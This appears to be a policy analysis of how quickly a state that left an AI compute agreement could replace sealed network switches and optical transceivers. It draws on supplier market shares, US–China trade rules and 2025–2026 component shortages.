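Newer protocols also require fewer features from switches. Meta (2026) designed MetaRoCE, which sends the packets of each transfer over many paths and has the network cards detect congestion and losses. The switches only need to spread traffic over parallel paths and mark packets when queues build up, which Meta says every switch can already do. The sender no longer has to resend everything after a lost packet, so switches do not have to pause traffic from their neighbours to prevent losses. On a cluster of 64 AMD servers, MetaRoCE kept about 86% of its throughput when 1% of packets were lost, and it still delivered useful bandwidth at 10% loss.

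For a state in a hurry, this widens the choice of switches but makes the network cards more important. Meta's test used programmable AMD cards, and Meta intends its software version for ordinary Linux machines as a reference for designers. Older cards may not run the protocol at full speed, so a state with older machines would more likely fall back on tuned RoCE, which Meta was using in 2024.

### Suppliers of switches

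Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco design most of the chips in fast Ethernet switches outside China, and they compete actively. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Morgan, 2026) described Marvell's latest chip, the Teralynx T100, in July. But all four companies rely mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to produce their fastest chips. A country cannot quickly build an equivalent from nothing. China's attempt to do so is covered below, with Huawei's network.

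Many more companies build the switches themselves. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that Celestica, a contract manufacturer, sold the most Ethernet switches for AI clusters in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Nvidia, Arista and Cisco. Accton is another large maker. IEEE ComSoc (2026) describes "white-box" makers, which supply hardware without a network brand's software, as the top choice of the largest cloud companies.

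White-box switches need an operating system from a separate source. SONiC, which Microsoft started, is open source and runs on chips from several designers, while Meta writes its own operating system. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, mentions a commercial system from DriveNets that turns commodity hardware into routers. He adds that ordinary companies mostly lack the skill to combine software and hardware this way, and that even cloud companies sometimes buy finished routers. The operator of a frontier cluster probably has that skill, but a government that had lost its engineers during a long halt might not.

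The 800G example needs few switches compared with the size of the market. Sales of data centre Ethernet switches were just over $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morgan, partly because component prices had risen. At the two sets of prices used above, the switches in the example cost about $94 million or $312 million, which is 1–3% of that quarter's sales. Manufacturers can also expand output of a new model quickly. They were only sending samples of 1.6T switches in the second quarter, Lightwave reports, but shipments passed a million ports in the third, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026). The switches in the example have 300,000 ports at 800G, equivalent to 150,000 at 1.6T. But other buyers have already ordered much of this output, and the market research firm Dell'Oro expects supply to limit sales for another one to two years, so even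 a small order may not be delivered early.

### Using one maker's transceiver in another's switch

Transceivers are easier to substitute than switches because several layers of standards cover them. Agreements among manufacturers fix a module's dimensions, its electrical connector and the commands a switch uses to control it. Ethernet standards fix the light signal, so modules from different makers can work at opposite ends of one fibre. A buyer can therefore usually put a third party's module into a Cisco or Arista switch, and an industry of companies making compatible modules depends on this.

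Fast modules are not all interchangeable. They come in two main shapes, QSFP-DD and OSFP, which do not fit into each other's sockets. OSFP modules for switches often have cooling fins, while many network cards take only a flat-topped version. The modules at the two ends of a link must also match in wavelength, fibre type and lane speed. Lane speed matters more as the market moves to 1.6T, because the newest modules send 200 gigabits per second on each lane, twice as much as most 800G modules. Fibre is less of a problem. Lightwave cites advice from the vendor FS.com that existing fibre trunks can stay in use alongside the new equipment.

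Some switches also read the maker's identity from the module's memory and refuse unapproved brands or show a warning. Sellers of compatible modules get around this by programming in the expected code, and operators who control their own switch software can remove the check. A harder problem is that modules that meet the standard can still produce too many errors when paired with each other or with a particular switch. Cloud companies test each combination before they order in bulk. A state could save some of this testing time by ordering the same models it had used before, if it had kept good records of the sealed equipment.

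### No open-market equivalent for NVLink switches

Nvidia's scale-up network is the main exception, because only Nvidia makes NVLink switches and an accelerator's NVLink ports cannot connect to an Ethernet or InfiniBand switch. In H100 servers, the NVLink switch chips are on the same board as the accelerators, where inspectors could not easily remove them. In Nvidia's racks of 72 accelerators, the switch chips are in separate trays that slide out.

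If an agreement put those trays under seal, their owner could not order substitutes from another company. The owner would have to retrieve the sealed trays, persuade or force someone else with Nvidia equipment to hand over theirs, or send all traffic through the much slower scale-out network. Sealing a few trays per rack might therefore delay a breakout for longer than sealing every Ethernet switch in the building. But it would also remove the links that the accelerators use to run large models, impairing the inference they were left in place to do.

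Rival companies have tried to create an open alternative called UALink. AMD's first Helios racks carry UALink messages over Ethernet instead of through dedicated UALink switches, which Shilov warned could reduce their performance (2026, *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*). In December, Marvell cancelled its dedicated UALink switches to concentrate on Ethernet (Shilov, 2026, *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*). Astera Labs has had more success with its Scorpio switch chips, which it expected to become its largest source of revenue by the end of 2026 because of demand for scale-up networks (Liu, 2026, *Astera Labs sees switch chips becoming biggest revenue driver*).

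Ethernet is also taking part of this market. Ethernet scale-up deployments reached volume production in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026). These products cannot replace a switch in an Nvidia rack, because the accelerators there still need NVLink. The owner of a rack built around Ethernet would have a better chance of finding substitutes, though the switch trays may be specific to the rack and its software. Sealing scale-up switches would therefore constrain some states more than others, depending on whose accelerators they had bought.

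## Chinese transceiver makers and the American plan to do without them

A state rebuilding the 400G network in the example above would need about 90 transceivers for every switch. The easiest place to get them is China, whose two largest makers, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, earned almost half of the world's data centre optics revenue in early 2026. American companies design the most important chips in these modules and make many of the lasers, but they assemble far fewer modules than Chinese companies do. Even so, the US government has been drafting a ban on new Chinese models. The two countries would therefore start rebuilding their networks with different strengths, and each sells parts that the other needs.

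### How a transceiver is made

An 800G module typically receives data from the switch as eight electrical streams, called lanes, of 100 gigabits per second each. The circuit board distorts these signals, so a digital signal processor (DSP) first cleans them up. A modulator then varies the brightness of a laser beam to match the data. Lenses focus the light into the fibre, and an isolator, which lets light pass in only one direction, keeps reflections out of the laser. At the other end of the fibre, a photodiode in the second module turns the light into a weak current, an amplifier strengthens it, and another DSP cleans it up.

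The choice of laser depends mostly on distance. Short-range modules use small, cheap lasers whose output the electronics vary directly. Longer-range modules often use an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines laser and modulator on one chip of indium phosphide. The alternative is silicon photonics, in which a steady laser shines into modulators on a silicon chip. One laser can feed several lanes, so this design needs fewer lasers. Innolight sells 400G and 800G modules of all these types.

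Chips usually make up more than half the material cost of a fast transceiver, according to Zhongji Innolight's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Lenses, isolators and other passive parts add another 10–20%.

To assemble a module, the maker mounts the chips on a small circuit board, wires them up and aligns the optical parts, often by moving a part until the most light gets through and then gluing it in place. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) describes the required precision as nanometre-level. The maker then calibrates and tests each module. According to Cignal AI's *FCC ban on new Chinese optical modules* (2026), lasers are scarce, but assembly, testing and approved production capacity limit the industry's ability to replace Chinese output more.

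Large buyers also have to approve a module before they use it. Zhongji Innolight says a customer inspects the factory and certifies the supplier, then certifies each product. A government in a hurry could reorder models it had already approved, or accept unapproved modules and replace the ones that failed.

Innolight makes most of its modules to order, so its warehouses probably hold few unsold ones. A government would have to take modules that the factory was making for other customers. Because transceivers are fairly standardised, many of these would work in the government's switches.

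Co-packaged optics would make substitution harder. In this design, the optical parts sit next to the switch chip instead of in plug-in modules, so a state would have to replace both together. Nvidia and Broadcom have introduced such switches, but Nikkei Asia's *AI demand strains supplies of lasers, fiber, and other optical tech* cites a Bank of America estimate of only $100 million for sales in 2026, compared with TrendForce's forecast of $26 billion for AI-related transceivers that year.

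### Innolight and Eoptolink

Innolight's revenue reached 41.78 billion yuan (about $6.2 billion) in the first half of 2026, and its profit more than tripled to 13.65 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Zhongji Innolight's H1 2026 net profit surges*. That half-year revenue exceeded the total for all of 2025, which The Standard's *China's Zhongji Innolight seeks 55 billion Hong Kong listing* gives as 38.24 billion yuan. Eoptolink is smaller but has also grown quickly. Cignal AI estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 Innolight had $2.6 billion in revenue from data centre optics and Eoptolink $1.1 billion, out of $7.7 billion worldwide.

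Bamboo Works reports that international sales made up 95% of Innolight's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Cignal AI estimates that the largest American cloud companies account for over 60% of its business. Innolight is a major supplier to Google, and Eoptolink to Nvidia and Amazon, according to Nikkei Asia. Nvidia sells transceivers under its own name but does not make them. According to *Chinese optical transceiver ban*, by the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide, Innolight and Eoptolink supply about 60% of Nvidia's 800G modules.

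Innolight is based in Suzhou, near Shanghai, but both companies have built high-volume production lines in Thailand. Counterpoint Research says modules for American customers often go through final assembly and testing in Southeast Asia. Cignal AI adds that Innolight and other Chinese makers are rapidly expanding in Thailand and Indonesia. Yicai Global's *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing* reports Innolight planned to spend 30% of the proceeds on more transceiver capacity worldwide.

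Sales give a rough idea of how fast these companies could supply a cluster. At the two sets of prices used above, the 350,000 modules in the 400G example cost $133 million or $292 million. Innolight's revenue reached that amount every 5 to 10 days in the first quarter of 2026, and Eoptolink's every 11 to 24 days. The shorter times are probably more accurate, because the higher prices include Nvidia's margin. The 400,000 modules of the 800G network equal 6 to 12 days of Innolight's sales.

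These times assume that a company gives its entire output to one customer and is already making the right models. A factory that had switched to 1.6T modules might need to change its production lines and order different chips before it could make 400G modules again.

### China's share of world supply

Published figures for China's share range from 56% to two-thirds, largely because they measure different things. The lowest is TrendForce's forecast, reported by I-Connect007, that Chinese companies will have about 56% of the world's contract manufacturing capacity for optical modules in 2026.

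| What the estimate counts | Chinese companies' share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Modules supplied | Nearly two-thirds | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from data centre transceivers | About 60% | Counterpoint Research |
| Revenue from data centre optical components, first quarter of 2026 | About 60% | Cignal AI |
| Contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | About 56% | TrendForce |
| Capacity of Innolight, Eoptolink and other exporters to North America, 2026 | About 46% | TrendForce |

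Chinese companies have a higher share of modules than of revenue, which implies that their modules are somewhat cheaper on average. News reports sometimes mix up the categories. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) has a headline that gives the 56% as China's market share, although the figure measures capacity.

Estimates of Innolight's share also vary. Counterpoint Research puts it at about 27% of transceiver revenue in 2025. Cignal AI puts it at 34% of component revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25% a year earlier.

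The figures in the table are based on the nationality of the company, not the location of the factory. A module that Innolight assembles in Thailand counts as Chinese, while one that the American company Coherent assembles in China does not. A government planning to requisition modules would need the number made in factories on its own territory, which these estimates don't give.

### What Beijing could requisition

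The Chinese government could order factories in China to fill its orders first, but it would gain little by redirecting only the modules they already sell at home. Bamboo Works puts Innolight's Chinese sales in the first half of 2026 at 2.16 billion yuan, or about $320 million. The modules for the 400G example would equal two and a half to five and a half months of those sales, so Beijing would have to divert exports to get them in a week or two.

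Diverting exports would also give China access to faster modules. According to Counterpoint Research, leading Chinese makers earn more than 90% of their 800G and 1.6T revenue abroad, and American limits on AI chip exports keep Chinese cloud companies on clusters that need only 100G and 400G modules. A Chinese cluster built around older accelerators could use 400G modules instead.

Innolight's factories in Thailand are a less certain source of supply. Beijing could tell Innolight to ship their output to China, but the Thai government could stop the shipments, perhaps under American pressure. If most of the 800G production has moved to Thailand, the factories in China might take several times as long to make the replacement transceivers as the company-wide sales figures suggest.

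Chinese factories also depend on foreign chips. Innolight and Eoptolink buy fast signal processors from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, according to Counterpoint Research. They buy lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent, both American, and from Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. Innolight says the suppliers of electrical chips for speeds of 200G and above are mainly overseas.

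If Washington cut off signal processors on the first day of a breakout, Chinese factories could continue until their stock ran out. An ordinary module needs one signal processor, so the 400G example needs 350,000. The example equals at most ten days of Innolight's sales, so enough parts for two weeks of normal production would cover it, provided they were in China and fit the right models. Ten such clusters would need about seven to fourteen weeks of parts, and it is much less safe to assume that the factories would have that many in stock.

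Beijing could stretch its stocks by pooling those of several makers or taking used modules out of ordinary data centres. Innolight also sells 800G models that leave out some or all of the signal processing, an option discussed below with Huawei's network. Fast lasers would be the next problem, although silicon photonics reduces the number needed.

An agreement could use this dependence. Inspectors would struggle to track every transceiver that leaves a factory, but two companies supply most of the fast signal processors and could report unusually large orders from Chinese makers. These reports would give some warning of stockpiling before a breakout, though they would not show how many chips those makers already had.

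### The American draft ban

The United States faces the opposite problem, because its cloud companies buy most of their optics from Chinese suppliers. In August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Officials hoped to publish the ban before the end of the year, and it would take effect on publication. Its four unnamed sources said the FCC could still change or drop the ban.

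The stated aim is to prevent Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting data centres. Cignal AI sees no real security risk, since a transceiver has no outside management connection and cannot store or analyse the data passing through it. Innolight's shares still fell by as much as 16% after the report, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*.

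The FCC has a say over transceivers because most electronic devices emit radio-frequency energy, and companies need its authorisation before importing or selling them. It refuses authorisation to equipment on its Covered List, a register of products that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) confirms that the agency cannot add products to the list on its own initiative. It needs a finding from one of the bodies named in law, which in recent cases have included a panel of security agencies and the Defense Department.

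Until late 2025, entries on the list named companies such as Huawei and ZTE. Newer entries cover whole types of foreign-made products, starting with drones in December 2025, then consumer routers, power inverters and some robots. In *The FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects a transceiver ban to follow the newer pattern, which would cover all foreign-made modules, including American designs assembled abroad. Makers could probably still apply for a conditional approval, which lets them keep importing while they move production to the United States.

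Cignal AI instead thinks the Reuters report points to a ban on particular companies. The difference matters to Innolight, which sells outside China under the name TeraHop. A ban on modules made in China would push more of its production to Thailand, while a ban on the company would also cover its Thai factories. A ban on all foreign-made modules would also affect many of the Western suppliers that are supposed to replace Innolight.

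In any of these forms, the ban as reported would leave installed modules in place and allow continued imports of models that are already authorised. It would mainly affect 1.6T modules and later generations, though Cignal AI points out that revised versions of 800G modules could count as new. The exemption for older models is a policy choice, since in October 2025 the FCC created a procedure for stopping imports of equipment it had already authorised while letting owners keep using what they have.

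The ban would do little to slow an American breakout directly, because a government determined to rebuild its clusters could suspend its own import rules. In the long run, the ban might even help a breakout by moving more assembly out of China. But China could still refuse to sell, so the speed of a breakout would depend on how much other makers could supply.

### What the FCC had decided by December

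Two news reports seem to disagree about whether Chinese transceivers escaped new restrictions. In August, *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) warned of new risks for transceiver makers, but Lee and Cheng's (2026) September headline was *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*. Both articles concern an order that the FCC adopted on 22 July, before Reuters reported on the draft ban.

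The July order denies authorisation to a device containing digital hardware from a company on the Covered List if the FCC would have refused the same device from that company. The definition is broad enough to include a transceiver with a signal processor. But the rule applies only to parts from companies the list identifies, and it leaves earlier authorisations in force. The FCC considered a wider ban on parts from any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, which would have covered Innolight and Eoptolink, but declined to adopt it for lack of evidence in the record.

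Some of the confusion may come from the Defense Department's separate list of alleged Chinese military companies. The department added Innolight in June, and Innolight rejected the designation, according to Electronics360. Being on that list does not by itself put a company on the FCC's list, which has a different legal basis. Li's warning makes sense as a comment on where the rules were heading, since the FCC also asked for views on stricter ones. But Lee and Cheng's headline fits what the July order did.

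Arnold & Porter noted that the FCC had announced no ban on transceivers by 2 September. The FCC appears to have made no decision by early December either. Cignal AI doubted from the start that the plan would survive. The administration exempted transceivers from tariffs in 2025, and after a trade truce with China that October it shelved import restrictions that included Chinese data centre equipment.

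### Supplying American clusters without China

Analysts agree that Western makers could not quickly replace Chinese ones. Counterpoint Research says Coherent and Lumentum lack the clean rooms, automated packaging and production yields to take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI expects Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that assembles optics for Nvidia and others, would need years to replace Innolight, Eoptolink and a third Chinese maker, HG Genuine. An analyst in Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be 'terrible,' analysts say* predicts that prices would rise sharply for all buyers because supply is already tight.

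These forecasts cover the whole Chinese contribution to a fast-growing market, but a single cluster needs far less. The table repeats the calculation above for three American makers, dividing the cost of the modules in the 400G example by each company's average daily sales. For Coherent and Lumentum, it applies Counterpoint Research's 2025 revenue shares to the $18 billion market that Vallo reported for that year. The other rows use Cignal AI's first-quarter 2026 sales figures.

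| Maker | Approximate daily sales ($ million) | Days of sales equal to the 350,000 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Innolight | 29 | 5–10 |
| Eoptolink | 12 | 11–24 |
| Coherent | 8.4 | 16–35 |
| Lumentum | 3.0 | 45–99 |
| Applied Optoelectronics | 0.9 | 147–324 |

Coherent could therefore supply the example cluster in roughly two to five weeks if Washington gave the order priority over all others. The figures for Coherent and Lumentum are probably too pessimistic, since data centre optics revenue doubled in the year to early 2026. But some of Coherent's factories are in China, where Beijing could close them or take their output. Lumentum makes its modules outside China but only recently returned to the business, by buying Cloud Light.

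Production in the United States is much smaller. Applied Optoelectronics aimed to have capacity for 100,000 800G modules a month by the end of 2025, 35% of it in the United States, according to Converge Digest. At that rate, its American lines would need about seven months to make the 250,000 switch modules in the 400G example. Its sales in early 2026 suggest it was making fewer than planned.

The United States also has the advantage of being home to the largest buyers. The 350,000 modules are about 0.6% of the more than 55 million fast modules shipped in 2025, and American cloud companies bought a large part of that total. An agreement would put many of those modules under seal, but it would be unlikely to remove every fast transceiver from ordinary data centres. The government could take modules from those sites, though this would disrupt cloud services. Technicians would have to find matching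 models and clean and test them, but this could still be quicker than waiting for a factory to make new ones.

### Indium and other Chinese materials

Beijing could respond by withholding materials. EMLs and the steady lasers in silicon photonics both use indium phosphide, and Fusion Worldwide says China produces about 70% of the world's refined indium. China's existing export controls on indium have worsened a shortage of indium phosphide, according to Nikkei Asia. TrendForce warns that China could also tighten exports of indium phosphide wafers and wafers with the laser layers already on them.

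A module maker outside China might have all the American chips it needs and still be unable to finish its modules for lack of a cheap part. Cignal AI notes that packaging, substrates and passive components come largely from China, and that Chinese controls on rare earths could cut off the supply of optical isolators.

Cutting off indium would take time to affect a single cluster. The metal goes from a refiner to a wafer maker, which supplies a laser factory, which supplies a module assembler, and each company has some material in stock or in production. If every module in the 400G example used one EML per lane, the cluster would need 2.4 million lasers. A laser chip is less than a millimetre long and one wafer yields thousands, so a few hundred wafers would probably be enough. Export controls could hold back the whole industry's expansion for years without stopping this order, whereas a shortage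 of isolators at the assembly plant would stop it within days or weeks.

Cignal AI argues that the United States would have little leverage if China withheld such components. That seems too pessimistic for a breakout, because Washington could withhold signal processors. China's factories can turn a stock of foreign chips into modules very quickly but would struggle to replace the chips. American companies have secure access to the chips and many of the lasers, but would need more assembly capacity and replacements for Chinese passive parts. Both countries could probably equip one cluster of 100,000 accelerators from stocks and diverted production. The difference between them would grow with the number of clusters, as China ran short of signal processors and the United States ran short of assembly lines.

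A third country with many accelerators but no optical industry would be in a weaker position than China or the United States. It could buy transceivers on the open market as long as the major suppliers were willing to sell. If China, the United States and the countries that host the suppliers' factories all enforced the agreement, the country would have to rely on smugglers, stockpiled modules or equipment already in its own networks.

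## Delivery times in two shortages, 2021–2023 and 2025–2026

Innolight sells as many transceivers in 5 to 10 days as there are in the 400G example, but an ordinary customer can't get them that quickly. In December 2025, lead times for an important type of laser used in transceivers stretched beyond 2027, according to TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025). A quoted lead time can be far longer than 5 to 10 days because it can include three waits. The order may sit behind earlier ones (queueing time). The factory then needs time to make the goods, even if it has every part (production time). If orders exceed what existing factories can make, some customers also have to wait for new capacity (expansion time).

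A government that puts its own order first avoids the queue, and if it needs only a small share of existing output, it does not have to wait for new factories. Production time is harder to avoid, and it is longest for chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, said in 2021 that processing a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Packaging and testing add about six weeks, so a fast switch chip or signal processor can take half a year to make.

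Laser makers go through a similar sequence, probably also lasting months, then cut up the wafers and run the lasers for long periods to find weak ones. Assembling a module or switch from finished parts is much quicker, probably taking a few days to a few weeks, including testing.

A busy factory finishes chips every day from wafers it started months ago. A government with priority could take the chips due out this week if they were the right model. It would have to wait a full half-year only if nobody had that model in production or in stock.

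### The switch shortage of 2021–2023

Network operators last faced very long waits for switches after the pandemic. In May 2021 Arista's chief executive, Jayshree Ullal, told investors that the company had to plan for 52-week lead times on many components. Broadcom, which makes many of the chips in Arista's switches, was still quoting about 50 weeks in 2022. By the trade group's figures, production could account for roughly half of that time, and the rest was mostly queueing.

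Demand for electronics had jumped while chip factories were already full. Shortages of cheap parts caused as much trouble as shortages of advanced ones. In spring 2022, Cisco could not ship some products because lockdowns in Shanghai had held up power supplies. Its backlog of product orders had reached almost $14 billion that February. Cisco redesigned some products around parts it could get, which helped but took engineering time.

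The waits shortened in 2023 as parts became available, and Arista's customers stopped ordering so far ahead. By November, less than two years after the large backlog, Cisco's product orders were 20% lower than a year earlier. Cisco estimated that its customers had one to two quarters' worth of delivered equipment that they had not yet installed.

This episode suggests that part of the queue consisted of orders that customers had placed early because they expected to wait. It does not show how fast a drop in demand alone would have cleared the queue, because supply improved at the same time as orders fell. The uninstalled equipment also matters for separation, because a state could rebuild a network from equipment in its own companies' warehouses unless inspectors had found and sealed it.

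### Fast transceivers and their lasers since 2025

In the current shortage, output has grown quickly but demand has grown faster. TrendForce put world shipments of transceivers of 800G and above at 24 million in 2025 and forecast nearly 63 million for 2026. Vallo expects about 150 million in 2026 and 2027. If that is the total for both years and TrendForce is right about 2026, shipments in 2027 would be almost 90 million.

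At the 2026 rate, factories worldwide make about 173,000 of these modules a day. They would take about a day and a half to make the 250,000 800G modules in the 400G example, and a little over two days to make the 400,000 in the 800G network. Ten 800G networks of that size would take about 23 days.

Lasers are the scarcest part. TrendForce says that Nvidia reserved a large share of the capacity for EMLs (lasers with a built-in modulator), which lengthened the wait for other buyers. By February 2026, Lumentum had allocated its entire EML output by contract until the end of 2027, according to Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc (LITE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. A new customer's wait of almost two years was therefore mostly queueing time rather than manufacturing time.

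Lumentum has kept falling further behind customer demand. MarketBeat reported in May that the gap between supply and demand exceeded 30% and that the company had to choose which customers to supply. That summer its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said shipments were more than 30% below customers' needs and the gap was still widening, according to 许 in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告*. Yet Converge Digest's *Lumentum revenue soars 90 as AI data center optics drive record quarter* reports that the company expected to make over 50% more EMLs in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In November its capacity was still effectively sold out, and a new contract had brought purchase commitments of more than $5 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026).

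Other estimates of the gap are similar. *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog) puts demand for fast data centre optics about 30% above supply, drawing on an August report by the research firm LightCounting. *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'* (권, 2026) mentions an analysis in which supply of some fast transceivers falls up to 60% short.

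These figures may exaggerate the need. Cloud companies that used to buy from two or three suppliers are now contacting five to seven, according to the IEEE blog. If some of them ask several suppliers for the same modules, the industry counts that demand more than once.

### Indium phosphide in late 2026

The indium phosphide wafers used to make these lasers are also scarce. According to two Yole Group analysts in Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics* from October, wafer makers' nominal capacity is about twice what the market needs. But some wafers fail to meet specifications, long-term contracts reserve others, and every shipment from China has needed government approval since February 2025. The remaining supply covers only part of the demand in 2026. The price of a six-inch wafer rose by about 70% between 2024 and 2026, to roughly $4,000.

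The analysts expect the industry to need two to three years to catch up. They repeated that estimate on 4 December in Compound Semiconductor's *A seismic shift in the supply chain*, although they had by then cut their forecast for 2031 sales of AI-related laser and other optical chips from $43.5 billion to around $30 billion. Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, also described indium phosphide as tightly constrained in late November. In August, however, Liu (2026) reported in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand* that suppliers said China had recently eased some export controls on wafers.

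Wafer makers are expanding fast. AXT is doubling its capacity in 2026 and again in 2027, and Sumitomo Electric wants to triple its output between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2028. JX Advanced Metals has committed up to $755 million to a seven- to tenfold increase. Larger wafers would also help, since a six-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of a four-inch one. But large indium phosphide crystals are brittle and prone to defects, and companies still make 80% of lasers on wafers of four inches or less.

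Vallo, who also works at Yole, objects to the phrase "InP shortage". He argues that the main problem is a lack of factories that can turn wafers into reliable lasers for the newest modules, rather than a lack of raw wafers. Applied Optoelectronics, a Texas maker of lasers and transceivers, fits his view. It told investors in August that it had secured enough wafers until the end of 2027, according to Earnings Whispers' *Applied Optoelectronics, Inc. Q2 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), but it still could not make enough lasers for all its customers.

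In either case, the few hundred wafers needed for the 400G example would be a small purchase, since 500 six-inch wafers would cost about $2 million. A state would gain more from access to a working laser factory, or to lasers that other customers had ordered.

### How fast makers can add capacity

A new laser line takes about two years to reach high volume. Thompson Lin, the chief executive of Applied Optoelectronics, said in August that a company ordering equipment then would need at least 21 to 24 months. Lumentum expects its additional factory in Greensboro, North Carolina, to start up in early 2028, according to MarketBeat. The machines that grow the laser layers on wafers are also on back order.

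Existing factories can often expand sooner. Statementdog reports that in early 2026 Lumentum was planning to add 40% to its indium phosphide capacity over three quarters, and that it completed more than half of the expansion in the first quarter. Lumentum presumably had some of the equipment on order already, so a government that had ordered none could not count on the same pace.

Transceiver makers appear able to expand even faster. Applied Optoelectronics had capacity for nearly 100,000 modules of 800G and 1.6T a month at the end of March 2026 and nearly 200,000 by early August. It planned to reach 650,000 by the end of the year, according to 권, and more than 930,000 later. Its lines can make either speed, with different final tests.

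However, the company's sales are much lower than these capacities would allow. Its 800G modules brought in $12.8 million in the second quarter. That is about 28,000 modules at $450 each or 15,000 at $879, the two prices used above, whereas a capacity of 100,000 a month would yield 300,000 in a quarter. Part of the difference is because some of the lines were new and customers were still approving products.

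Parts shortages also held Applied Optoelectronics back. One customer had ordered more than $200 million of 1.6T modules and wanted all of them by the end of 2026, but the company could promise only $70–80 million worth in the fourth quarter. Because it makes its own lasers, it was waiting mainly for signal processors and amplifier chips. Lin said assembly capacity was not the problem for this order.

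Later results suggest the expansion has fallen behind schedule. In August Lin expected capacity to allow more than $500 million in fourth-quarter revenue, but by November the company forecast $385–420 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Returns to GAAP Profit on AI Transceiver Surge* (2026). Both figures include cable television equipment. A government that requisitioned the company's output in December would therefore probably get far fewer than 650,000 modules a month. It would also be taking them from customers with firm claims, since the company had sold its capacity in advance until mid-2027 and announced a multi-year deal with a large cloud company in *AOI Announces Multi-Year Long-Term Agreement with Tier-1 Hyperscale Datacenter Customer* (2026).

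### Switches and memory chips in 2026

Switch makers are also waiting for parts. In November 2025 Arista told investors that many components, including memory and switch chips, had lead times of 38 to 52 weeks. Demand has grown since then. Arista's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 38% higher than a year earlier, and Cisco reported 40% growth in orders, according to the IEEE blog.

The memory shortage has affected even older equipment. Applied Optoelectronics blamed it when one of its customers could not get enough 100G switches in the summer of 2026. The customer then bought fewer transceivers, which reduced the company's expected third-quarter sales by $20–25 million. A state that requisitioned plenty of transceivers but too few switches would have some transceivers it could not use.

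The table brings together the waits for the four main products. Production times for lasers, modules and finished switches are rough estimates.

| Product | Quoted lead time or queue | Production with parts at hand | New capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EML lasers | Beyond 2027, as of December 2025 | Several months | 21–24 months for a new line, less at an existing site |
| Transceivers | Capacity sold until mid-2027 at Applied Optoelectronics | Days to a few weeks | About four months to double nominal capacity at Applied Optoelectronics |
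| Switch chips | About 50 weeks in 2022, 38–52 weeks in late 2025 | Up to 26 weeks | Over three years for TSMC's first factory in Arizona |
| Finished switches | Depends mainly on chips and other parts | Days to a few weeks | About one quarter to go from samples to volume shipments of 1.6T switches |

How long a state waits for equipment for one cluster depends mainly on whether it can get ahead of other customers. New factories would matter if the state wanted to equip dozens of clusters and had lost access to foreign suppliers.

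### Jumping the queue

Companies already pay for priority with suppliers. Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent in March 2026 to secure lasers, according to 许. Applied Optoelectronics told investors that it had to pay some important suppliers extra fees, apparently for faster delivery.

The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its orders and fill them before others, and it used the act to obtain ventilators in 2020. The Chinese government has at least as much power over factories in China, but neither government can give such orders to a foreign supplier.

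The government would also have to trace an order back through several layers of suppliers and give it priority at each one. Moving the order to the front at the assembly plant achieves little if the plant has no signal processors, as happened with the 1.6T order in Texas.

### If AI companies stopped building

Halting the construction of AI data centres would shorten the queue without any government order. If demand is 30% above supply, as LightCounting estimates, orders would have to fall by about 23% to match supply. Applied Optoelectronics put its customers' demand at 20–40% above what it could supply, which implies a fall of 17–29%. Lumentum's orders would have to fall by somewhat more than 30%, and orders for the scarcest modules mentioned by 권 by as much as 60%. Most of the fastest modules go to AI clusters, so a halt would probably reduce orders by more than most of these figures.

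An agreement that banned only frontier training might have much less effect. Inference also needs fast networks, and Dell'Oro expects AI-related demand to produce more than half of the growth in front-end switch sales over the next few years. If companies kept building data centres to run existing models, they would keep ordering transceivers, and the shortage could continue. A state that left the agreement would then still need suppliers to fill its orders ahead of other customers' orders.

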